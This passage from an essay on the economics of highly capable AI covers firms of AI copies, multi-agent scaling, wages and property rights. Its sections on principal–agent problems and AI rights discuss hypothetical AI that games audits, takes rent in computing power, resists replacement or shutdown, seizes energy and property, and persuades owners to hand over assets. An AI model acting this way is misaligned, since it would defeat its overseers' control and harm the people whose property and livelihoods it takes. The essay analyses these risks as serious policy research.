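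Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run an entire economy. Some countries might then put all their productive resources under one AI and outcompete countries that did not. The argument requires AI that can do people's jobs, but not better than people do. It also doesn't imply that one country would dominate, since any country with similar AI could reorganise the same way.

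Firms could also spread into more industries. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which the cost of keeping different skills in one firm falls gradually, but the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. A modest improvement in AI could therefore have a large effect on how firms are organised. The large firms would not necessarily have the power to raise prices.

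Dai's conclusion relies on shared goals removing most coordination costs. Experiments with teams of *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, show that other coordination problems remain. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) built each team from a single model. As the number of agents increased, performance rose and then fell, while the amount of text generated grew with the square of the number of agents. On logic and abstract algebra, going from one agent to eight cut the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B by about 27%, as the agents repeated one another and followed conflicting lines of reasoning.

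Llama-3.1-70B is far weaker than current models, so the size of that loss is weak evidence about future firms. Broader tests suggest that the way agents are organised matters as well as their number. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. It found that mistakes spread more easily in teams without central checking, and that coordination helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams do best on work that divides into separate parts, and can do worse than one agent when each step depends on the last. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a structure that restricted which agents communicated with each other reduced coordination overhead.

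Identical workers also make identical mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure how many members of an AI team contribute independent evidence. A standard formula in statistics shows why the number can be small. If *N* estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ (rho), averaging them is as informative as averaging this many independent estimates:

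*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, ten agents are worth about five independent ones, 100 are worth nine and 10,000 are worth ten. A large firm of copies could still do an enormous amount of work, but asking more copies whether a plan was sound would soon stop helping. Hadfield and Koh warn that errors could also spread between firms that use the same AI. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in share value within 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse.

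### Reasons to expect many organisations

Patel also expects much larger firms, but not necessarily a single firm that runs the whole economy. A company's plans need an outside test of success, and in a market that test is profit or loss. A company that mostly deals with itself can become very efficient at making things that nobody wants. Klein and Wieczorek add the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that local knowledge changes too quickly for a central planner to keep up. A more capable AI could process far more of this knowledge, but it would also be planning for a more complicated economy, so it isn't clear that greater ability would make central planning work.

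In Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), as in his growth model, the workers are brain emulations. They are copied extensively but are individually no more able than humans. Copies of a few hundred unusually productive people do most of the work, yet firms, managers and labour markets survive. But emulations keep their human motives, so the book is less informative about the workers Dai imagines, who all want what the chief executive wants.

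In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and they reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding the whole economy that the accounts helped to run. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people and even more AI agents to form changing groups, with agents splitting into copies to handle parts of a problem and then combining the results. Such a society would need defined roles, much as a courtroom needs a judge and lawyers, whoever they are.

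Evans and colleagues cite their own experiments with the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models worked through hard problems by simulating debates between different points of view, and encouraging these debates improved their accuracy. This is evidence that disagreement helps AI reason, but not that there will be many separate organisations, because one enormous company could hold all of the debates internally.

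### Delegating to an agent who knows more

Even if AI workers shared their chief executive's goals, the firm's owners would still have to trust the chief executive. Patel expects this problem to get worse, because an AI in charge would know almost everything about the company while its shareholders would know almost nothing. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, many companies keep a human board of directors above a fully automated management.

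Economists call this a *principal–agent problem*. A principal, such as a shareholder, hires an agent, such as a manager, who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. The extra pay the agent can get as a result is an *agency rent*. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the theory to people who delegate to AI and to AI that delegates to other AI.

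In a simple version of the theory, rents depend on how well the principal can judge the work. Careful work is worth $200 to the principal and costs the agent $20 of effort, while careless work costs the agent nothing and is worthless. The principal can't observe effort or fine the agent, but can pay a bonus if the work passes an audit. Careful work passes 80% of the time. To make careful work worthwhile for the agent, the bonus has to be at least $20 divided by the difference between the pass rates for careful and careless work.

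| Chance that careless work passes | Bonus needed | Average pay for careful work | Agency rent | Left for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $50 | $40 | $20 | $160 |
| 60% | $100 | $80 | $60 | $120 |
| 70% | $200 | $160 | $140 | $40 |
| 75% | $400 | $320 | – | Not worth hiring |

An agent who gets better at making careless work look careful can take most of the gains, but the principal is never worse off than if it had hired no one. An AI may not want money, but it could take its rent in computing power.

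In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson uses this research to argue against the fear that more capable AI agents would leave people disastrously worse off. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, which Hanson treats as infinitely smart, and still typically find modest rents and losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs managers for the kingdom, and suspects the child would do better by choosing abler ones. If the losses grow only in proportion to what the agents produce, the principal still gains from more capable agents.

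Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, argue that this research rarely covers a capability gap between principal and agent. After searching widely and consulting several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models assume that both are perfectly rational and that the principal knows every action the agent could take.

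The example above makes the same assumption. The principal knows that careless work is the only danger and how often it passes the audit, and so knows when not to hire. Suppose the agent can also pass every audit by doing something that will cost the principal $10,000 one year later. A principal who hasn't thought of this might pay the bonus. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that economists can easily write a model with such a principal. Economists may give the model little attention because its conclusion follows so directly from its assumptions.

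Carlier and Davidson conclude that the research provides little evidence either for or against disaster. They also note that most models assume enforceable contracts, which might not hold if AI were powerful enough to ignore a court. Competition could help the principal because AI is easy to copy, so people could make several AIs bid for the same work and choose the one that demands the smallest rent. But Hanson lists several conditions that make delegation harder, including hidden actions and agents who can easily coordinate. Copies of one AI might coordinate easily, so competition between them could be weaker than between the same number of unrelated agents.

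More capable AI could also make human supervision counterproductive. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which each decision-maker in a chain can correct earlier errors or introduce new ones. Those with the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced should decide last. Suppose a human reviewer corrects half of an AI's mistakes but makes 5% of its correct answers wrong. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, review lowers the error rate to 14%. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, the same review raises the error rate to just over 7%. A firm might then remove the reviewer, or keep one because the law requires it or because a rare mistake could be catastrophic. But the firm can make this calculation only if someone can tell which answers were right.

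### The agents behind the Navier–Stokes result

The best-known large team of AI agents so far produced the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate with one another, and gave the groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the equations always have smooth solutions, and others tried to prove that they sometimes do not.

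A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other mathematical problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights and share them between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

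The agents generated about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, while working on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages. Even if the successful group sent all of these messages, each of its agents sent only about 270, or three an hour. One message between every pair of agents would have required about 50 million messages. The agents therefore seem to have done most of their work separately, which avoids much of the coordination overhead found in small experiments.

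Some of this would be impossible for a human organisation. OpenAI assembled a very large research team within days. When a better-trained version of the model became available during the project, OpenAI switched the agents to it, whereas a university could not replace its whole mathematics department with better mathematicians halfway through a proof. In other ways the project resembled an ordinary research institute: people chose the problems, assigned the groups and decided when to share results.

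OpenAI has not said how the agents within a group divided their work, whether some directed others or how they settled disagreements. It also did not report a test of the same model with fewer agents and the same total computing power. The model was much more capable than its predecessors, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the success came from better individual agents and how much from using 10,000 of them.

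Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's result relied heavily on a method developed by two mathematicians outside the project, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also relied heavily on this method when they used several AI models to solve closely related problems. They had a computer-checked proof for fluids without friction by 22 August, before OpenAI's project began. A small human team with AI could thus come close to OpenAI's result, although it took most of a year and OpenAI's agents took days. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the computing for OpenAI's project cost several million dollars.

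A mathematical proof is also unusually easy to delegate, because a computer can check it. Converting this one into a checkable form took another 17 hours, after which nobody had to trust the agents or understand how they had worked together.

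## Trade and wages between humans and far more capable AI

AI could still gain from trading with people even if it were better than them at everything. The economist David Ricardo explained why in 1817 with the example of trade between England and Portugal. Each side has a *comparative advantage* in the goods it can make by giving up less of other goods than the other side would, and both can gain if each makes more of those goods and trades for the rest.

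### Comparative advantage at any gap

Suppose that in an hour a person can make one drawing or one meal, and an AI with a robot body can make 1,000 drawings or 100 meals. The AI gives up ten drawings for every meal it cooks, but the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in meals, even though the AI cooks 100 times as fast.

If a meal trades for five drawings, the person can cook for an hour and get five drawings instead of the one they could have made in that time. The AI gets a meal for 18 seconds of drawing instead of 36 seconds of cooking. Any price between one and ten drawings per meal leaves both better off.

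| What the AI can make in an hour | Drawings it gives up per meal | Most the person can earn per hour | Time the AI needs to cook a meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 drawings or 100 meals | 1 | 1 drawing (no gain from trade) | 36 seconds |
| 1,000 drawings or 100 meals | 10 | 10 drawings | 36 seconds |
| 1 million drawings or 100 meals | 10,000 | 10,000 drawings | 36 seconds |
| 1 billion drawings or 100 million meals | 10 | 10 drawings | 36 microseconds |

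How much a person can gain from trading with an AI depends on how much the AI's lead differs between the two goods they trade. If the AI became a million times faster at producing both, the person's possible gain would stay the same, but the time the AI saves by trading would shrink from seconds to microseconds.

Having many AIs would even help people in this example. If the AIs want more meals than people can cook, they have to cook some themselves, so the price of a meal rises to ten drawings and people get all the gains from trade. Pascual Restrepo notes in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that a country much larger than its trading partner likewise makes both goods and sets their relative price.

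The result relies on several assumptions:

- The number of AIs is fixed, so more cooking means less drawing.
- Each side owns what it makes and can refuse to trade.
- Dealing with the other side costs almost nothing.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses could never refuse to work for their owners, so the theory of comparative advantage did not apply to them. Whether people could still refuse depends on whether their property stays secure.

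### The wage when anyone can run another AI

If an owner can start a second AI to draw, the first can cook without giving up any drawings. A meal then costs only the AI time that goes into it. Suppose an AI costs $10 an hour to run. At 100 meals an hour, each meal costs ten cents. A person who cooks one meal an hour can't earn more than ten cents an hour, because buyers could get the same meal from another AI. More generally:

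highest wage = hourly cost of running the AI ÷ human-hours of work it does in an hour

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, compares humans trading with a superintelligence to selling a cookie to the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Even if Arnault valued the cookie at more than $77, he wouldn't pay that much when he could buy the same cookie elsewhere for less.

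Comparative advantage still holds when a person's work earns only ten cents an hour, but it doesn't guarantee the person a job. In the US, the job would be illegal because the federal minimum wage is $7.25. Even without a minimum wage, hiring and supervising the person might cost an employer more than the work was worth.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo applies the same reasoning to a whole economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. For each kind of work:

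amount done = hours of human labour + computing power used / α

Here α is the computing power needed to replace one hour of human labour. It may be very large for work such as therapy, where AI might have to make up for the lack of a human touch.

*Bottleneck work* is work the economy needs more and more of to keep growing, because its price would otherwise rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy and advancing science. *Supplementary work* can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows, and might include hospitality or the arts.

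As computing power grows, AI takes on all the bottleneck work. If only people did some of it, their limited labour would hold back everything else, so it would pay to add AI. People can still work alongside the AI, but an hour of their labour is then worth only the computing power it saves:

wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to replace the worker

If replacing an hour of someone's work takes 50 units of computing power, and each unit rents for $1, the wage is $50 an hour whether the economy has a billion units or a trillion. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but they earn less than the computing power needed to replace them would cost, since otherwise it would pay to automate that work too.

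Output keeps growing with the supply of computing power, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo puts an upper limit on that share by measuring people's work as the computing power needed to replace it. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers can perform about 10^21. The table assumes that replacing each of 8 billion people takes the computing power of one brain.

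| World computing power (operations per second) | Highest possible labour share if a brain performs 10^16 | If a brain performs 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10^26 | 44% | 99% |
| 10^28 | 0.8% | 44% |
| 10^30 | 0.008% | 0.8% |

AI may need much less computing power than a brain. Even at the lower figure for a brain, 10^21 operations per second would be enough for only 100,000 brains, far fewer than the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate for a single company. So labour's share could fall much sooner than the table suggests.

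### Why wages need not fall below today's level

Total wages can rise even as their share of a growing economy shrinks. Restrepo shows that in his model, total wages never fall below their level before AI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If wages outside fell below what the zone could pay, workers would move there, so competition keeps total wages at least that high.

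Individual workers can still lose. A translator may earn a high wage because few people can do the work, and that premium disappears once AI can do it too. In the extreme case of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, but wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Other wages grow faster than they would have without it.

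Restrepo's result may seem to contradict a wage of ten cents an hour, but prices can fall along with wages. Suppose a loaf of bread takes six minutes of labour and nothing else. At $20 an hour it costs $2, and at ten cents an hour it costs one cent, so an hour's pay buys ten loaves either way. The outcome changes if a loaf also needs land and energy:

| | Before AI | AI work at ten cents per human-hour | The same, with land and energy twice as expensive |
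|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $20 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Labour cost of a loaf | $2.00 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Land and energy cost of a loaf | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Price of a loaf | $2.10 | $0.11 | $0.21 |
| Loaves an hour's pay buys | 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Restrepo acknowledges this exception. A zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land, so wages could fall. He finds that the total of wages and land income would still rise, but that doesn't help a worker who owns no land.

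### Wages below subsistence

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett guesses that there is a one-in-three chance of human wages falling too low to live on within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100 years. His argument uses a standard production function:

output = technology × labour^a × capital^b × land^c, with a + b + c = 1

Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.35 and *c* is 0.05. If AI increases the amount of labour a million-fold and nothing else changes, wages fall to about 1/250 of their former level. If machines, buildings and roads also increase a million-fold, wages only halve, and better technology could offset that by doubling productivity. The main danger in the near term is therefore that AI workers multiply much faster than the machines, buildings and roads they need.

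Barnett expects technology to eventually stop compensating for scarce land, because even 1% annual productivity growth for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, which he considers physically implausible. Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation eventually reduced the number of workers and brought wages back up to subsistence. AI workers don't need food, so their numbers could keep growing while human wages stayed below subsistence.

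The calculation assumes that other inputs can replace land fairly easily. If they can't, wages would fall further. Barnett's probabilities are personal guesses, but the production function shows that his conclusion is compatible with comparative advantage. Comparative advantage implies that people gain from trading, but not that they gain enough to live on.

People could still live well on income other than wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. They expect investments and government payments to support people in the same way. That would depend on whether people still own property and governments still share the gains with them.

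### Scarce computing power

The economics writer Noah Smith made an influential case for continued human employment in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that computing power will always be limited and that people don't need computing power to do their jobs. In his example, one gigaflop of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. The gigaflop is worth more in engineering, so the human doctor provides the appointment.

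The human doctor's pay depends on what a gigaflop costs to rent. At $50, a patient gains $950 from seeing the AI, more than from seeing the human doctor for free. The doctor can charge something only if the rent is above $800. Smith's argument therefore requires enough valuable uses for computing power, not just a few very valuable ones, to keep the rent that high.

Smith expects demand to keep up with supply because AI will make society richer and people will spend the extra wealth on more things for AI to do. The history of computing gives mixed evidence. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the speakers note that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillion-fold while computing's share of the economy has fallen. But Nvidia's H100 chip now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even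 though better chips are available, because more capable AI can do more valuable work on it. This supports Smith's mechanism, but three years of rapidly growing demand can't show that the growth will last.

The argument would be especially hard to sustain in a software intelligence explosion. If better algorithms let AI do the same work with a thousandth of the computing power, the price of computing power would have to rise a thousandfold to keep human wages where they were. That could happen if each chip produced a thousand times as much value, but it would be much less likely if scarce land, energy or equipment limited production.

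When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said good jobs were possible, not guaranteed. People and AI both need energy, so people could become poorer if data centres drove up its price far enough. Similarly, cars displaced horses partly because stables took up valuable city land. Smith thinks the high cost of chip factories may limit AI before energy does, but he supports laws to restrict how much land and energy data centres can use.

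*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that AI will not displace people as cars displaced horses, because people are far from perfect substitutes for AI and can specialise. *On comparative advantage and AGI* replies that we still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before cars, and that no economic law ensures a well-paid job for everyone who wants one.

### Work that people want a human to do

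The wage ceiling doesn't apply if customers insist on a human, because no amount of computing power can supply one. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects this kind of work to grow because people spend more on restaurants, entertainment and education as they get richer, and the person providing these services is often part of their value. In one experiment, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print if it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-made one. The experiment shows that people value human origin in art, but it didn't test how much they would pay for a human accountant.

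Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by Trammell, shows how a mild preference for human work could have a large effect. In its example, a person's satisfaction is:

10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

If the amount of human-made goods stays at 1 while the amount of machine-made goods rises from 1 to 5 to 10, labour's share of spending rises from 9% to 52% to 99%. People eventually have nearly all the machine-made goods they want, so they spend their money on human-made ones.

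Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall, because machines will keep providing new kinds of goods. New goods such as cars and smartphones have attracted spending before. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who overlooked this possibility might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend almost everything on singers. Human services also take time to enjoy, so if AI provides much better entertainment, people may not watch a human performer even for free.

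Trammell's prediction is about labour's share of income, and in the simplest models absolute wages still rise. Restrepo is sceptical that people will insist on human service for everything. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. Demand for human work could support high wages in some occupations, but it is a weaker reason to expect high wages in all of them.

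### Trading with ants

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes the argument that a far more capable AI wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. She argues that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes or finding leaks inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could live on about $3 of sugar a day and might accept $5, for which it could perhaps keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs. A human cleaner would charge about $35 an hour for the same work.

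According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want or promise to pay, and they may not be able to remember an agreement. If we could communicate with them, we might offer them honey to leave the house, and both sides would gain. AI can already communicate with people, so this obstacle wouldn't stop it from trading with us. Her cost estimates are guesses, but the argument only requires that ants could do some job for less than it is worth to us.

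If the gap is large enough, AI may eventually do everything that people can. Grace accepts that people could then become less useful to AI than ants could be to us, since ants can do some things that we can't, such as crawling through narrow cracks. People would have to compete by costing less than AI, and the cost of dealing with them could cancel the savings.

Suppose AI can do an hour of human work for ten cents. If explaining the job to a person and checking the result costs four cents, the person can earn at most six cents for that hour. If explaining and checking cost twelve cents, the person is not worth hiring even for free. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes a trade measured in energy, in which a person makes a cat video and exchanges it for two hamburgers. The person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves ten, so even a brief negotiation could use more energy than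 the AI saves.

Slow human speech alone would not rule out trade, because an AI could do other work while it waited for an answer, or leave the conversation to a simpler and cheaper AI. Better communication would lower the cost of each deal. But even with perfect communication, a deal would not be worthwhile if checking the person's work cost more than doing the work with AI.

### Capability and the cost of copies

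An AI with average human ability could affect wages more than one far better than any human, if it could be run cheaply in unlimited numbers. An AI six standard deviations above the best human in every profession, but limited to one copy at human speed, could do only one person's job at a time. Almost everyone else would keep their jobs, and its inventions might make them more productive. But if anyone could run unlimited copies of an AI only as good as an average worker for ten cents an hour, it would cap average workers' wages at that rate in every occupation it could do.

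Greater capability lowers the ceiling on human wages only if it makes AI work cheaper. An AI that does 100 times as much work per hour but costs 100 times as much to run doesn't change the ceiling. The gains from trade in Ricardo's theory don't depend on the size of the gap, and the fall in labour's share in Restrepo's model requires only enough computing power and AI that can do all the bottleneck work. A larger gap matters more directly when people and AI have to deal with each other, because human work is then less likely to be worth the cost of explaining and checking it.

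## Property, law and government when one side is far more capable

Trade between people and AI works only if people can keep what they own and earn. Forecasts in which people live on investments and government payments, such as the one Barnett and colleagues compare to Qatar, depend even more on property rights and government.

A retired teacher might own a flat and some shares in an AI company. Entries in a land registry and in the company's books establish that ownership. The entries have value because someone would notice a breach, a court would order the offender to put it right, and police would enforce the order. The people who control the police have also usually gained more from upholding property rights than from violating them.

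### How a gap affects records, monitoring and enforcement

AI could keep more accurate property records than people do, but a correctly recorded holding can still lose its value. Suppose a shareholder owns 100 of a company's 10,000 shares, and the company's AI management issues 990,000 new ones to other investors. The shareholder still has 100 shares, but they are now 0.01% of the company instead of 1%. Company law often lets shareholders object to such a plan, but they first have to understand it.

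A growing gap in capability therefore weakens monitoring most directly. Someone who can't follow a contract can't tell when the other side has broken it. The teacher could hire another AI to watch the company, but would then have to trust that AI, just as shareholders have to trust an AI chief executive.

Enforcement depends on who controls force, and that need not be the most intelligent party. A government that wants to seize property today needs thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and they may refuse. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, point out that with AI armies, far fewer people would have to cooperate. But software could also restrict an AI army more tightly than custom restricts soldiers, so Drago and Laine are unsure whether coups would become easier.

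If people can no longer monitor or enforce their claims, their property depends on the stronger side's interest in keeping the rules. Most disagreement about property and AI is over how long that interest would last.

### The case that shared law could survive

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) describes asking a class of students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid and easy to kill. Hanson thinks this is a mistake, and compares the decision to choosing a country to move to. An emigrant would look for a country of capable people who obey the law, and would care much less about how they answered a survey of values.

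Hanson expects robots and people to be useful partners as long as robots are only somewhat more capable. Once robots are vastly more capable, he thinks people would be more like retirees choosing a country. People would have few skills to sell and would mainly need robots to respect their property. Hanson thinks people could prosper for a long time if robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people.

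The size of the gap matters little in this argument, because AIs that seized the teacher's shares would weaken a rule that also protects their own shares from other AIs. But it requires many separate AIs that need protection from one another. A single AI running the whole economy, as in Dai's scenario, would have no such reason to keep the rule. AIs might also find it easy to make an exception to the rule for humans.

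Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law would have to change first. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If an AI shares only 40% of its developer's goals, the developer would rather replace it with one that shares 80%, and an AI pursuing its own goals has reason to resist. The result is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did.

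Salib and Goldstein would give AI the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Both sides gain from each contract, so a long series of contracts gives both more to lose from a conflict. An AI with property also has something a court can take away if it breaks the law. Without property, threatening the AI with punishment would achieve little, since it already expects the company to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down would be hard to trust, because it would burden only people, who could later withdraw it.

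Conflict also destroys resources. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of the total, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side's expected share from fighting is 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. The table extends the calculation to more powerful AI.

| AI's chance of winning | Resources the war destroys | What AI can expect from war | What people can expect from war | Most that people could get in a deal |
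|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% | 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2% |

A more powerful AI can demand a larger share. But as long as a war would still destroy a fifth of everything, even an AI that is almost certain to win does better by making a deal, in which people could keep up to a fifth. People lose nearly all their bargaining power only when the AI can also win without losing much. Salib and Goldstein accept that no cooperation is possible with an AI that powerful. They suggest keeping the potential losses from conflict high, for example with an off switch that works only some of the time or a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

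A deal also requires the two sides to roughly agree on their chances of winning. If each believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 56% from fighting, and no division can satisfy both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns of this danger between states, because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AI partly for the same reason.

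Salib and Goldstein's case is weaker on the benefits of trade than on the losses from war. As in Smith's argument, an AI short of chips might hire people, for example to maintain its servers. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would have a reason to take over the power supply and let people starve. If the gap were large enough, explaining tasks to people and checking their work could also take more resources than the work is worth. Whether people kept their property would then depend mostly on how much damage they could do in a conflict.

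Legal rights for AI would matter only within a limited range of AI power, because people can control a weak AI without granting it rights, and an extremely powerful one gains nothing from cooperating with them. Salib and Goldstein don't estimate how wide this range is. If AI crossed it in one year and a legislature needed two years to change the law, the rights would come too late. Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer to grant rights early, although that decision might be hard to reverse.

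### The Cherokee and foreign owners

The Cherokee Nation adopted many of the institutions of the United States, its stronger neighbour. By 1828 it had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper, and US treaties recognised its land. Georgia wanted that land, especially after settlers found gold there. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia kept enforcing them and President Andrew Jackson did not stop it. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and by common estimates about 4,000 died.

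The Cherokee had records of their claim, noticed the breach and won in court. They still lost their land, because nobody enforced the ruling and the stronger side wanted the land more than it wanted to keep its promises. Georgia gave the land to white settlers by lottery and protected the winners' titles. This is a serious problem for Hanson's argument, because the settlers took Cherokee land while keeping a working system of property law among themselves.

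Foreign property owners are a more encouraging case. Non-citizens can't vote in US federal elections, but American courts enforce their contracts and protect their property. Few governments tax foreigners so heavily that their property becomes worthless. Salib and Goldstein explain that doing so would lose a government the benefits of doing business with them. But in 1913 California barred Japanese and other Asian immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship from owning farmland, which local farmers also wanted.

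Both cases suggest that the weaker side's property is safest when the stronger side gains from its use, and least safe when the stronger side wants the same scarce resource. If so, AI that needed land or energy would be a greater threat to the teacher's flat than to a small human business that supplied AI with something useful.

Neither the Cherokee nor foreigners who own property in the United States faced a gap in intelligence. The Cherokee had fewer people and weapons than the settlers. Foreign owners often have governments that can retaliate, and Americans who own property abroad want other countries to respect it. People might have no comparable protection against AI.

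### Adults in the position of five-year-olds

A far more capable AI might be able to take someone's property legally, by persuading the owner to give it away. Parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants, sometimes by force or trickery but often just by pointing out a consequence or suggesting something new. Children also tend to adopt their family's religion and feelings about the country. If AI understood adults as well as parents understand young children, it might be able to shape adults' wishes just as easily.

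An AI that could change what people want would undermine the usual defence of free contracts, which is that both sides know what they want and agree only if they expect to benefit. A teacher might willingly sign over shares after months of conversation with an AI had changed the teacher's idea of a good life. A court that asked only whether the teacher had consented would find nothing wrong.

Many countries already protect children by letting them cancel most contracts and having an adult manage any large inheritance for them. Legislators could protect adults from AI in similar ways, for example with long cooling-off periods or a ban on certain kinds of persuasion. Free societies already restrict gambling and addictive drugs, so some protection of this kind is compatible with leaving most choices to individuals. But the more protection people needed, the less control they would have over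 their own property.

The analogy may understate the risk to humans in some ways and overstate it in others. Most parents love their children, and other adults can step in if they don't, whereas an AI might have no such affection and nobody more capable could supervise it. But adults can refuse to listen, ask a rival AI for advice or agree in advance not to make certain decisions alone, none of which a five-year-old can do well. Persuasion may also stop improving at some level of ability, since people can be stubborn in ways that no argument changes.

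### States that no longer need their people

Drago and Laine describe a danger that doesn't require AI to be more capable than the best humans. In most countries the government depends on people's work, because it taxes their wages and spending. Schools, roads and fair courts make people more productive, so they also raise tax revenue. If AI did nearly all the work, governments could get their revenue from the companies that own the AI, and would have much less reason to invest in people. This is called the *intelligence curse*.

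The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect AI to move other countries towards figures like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's, with AI taking the place of oil.

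But oil money has had very different effects in different countries. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s. Each then had one autocratic ruler for decades and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and a small group around the president kept most of the money.

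Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on their people when they believe it will help them stay in power. People without economic value can therefore still benefit if they can threaten the government. AI that replaced soldiers and police would weaken this threat too, which is why Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse.

Norway, whose oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, is the best counterexample. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and Drago and Laine cite research showing that other strong democracies also did not become less democratic after oil discoveries. This suggests that rich democracies could share the income from AI if their institutions were strong beforehand. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians as soldiers, officials and oil workers, and no country has tested whether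 a democracy can last when its government needs its citizens only for their votes.

The relevant gap here is between people who control AI and people who do not. It could become very large even if AI were only as good as an ordinary worker, as long as it was much cheaper.

### Why a modest gap could overwhelm institutions if it arrives quickly

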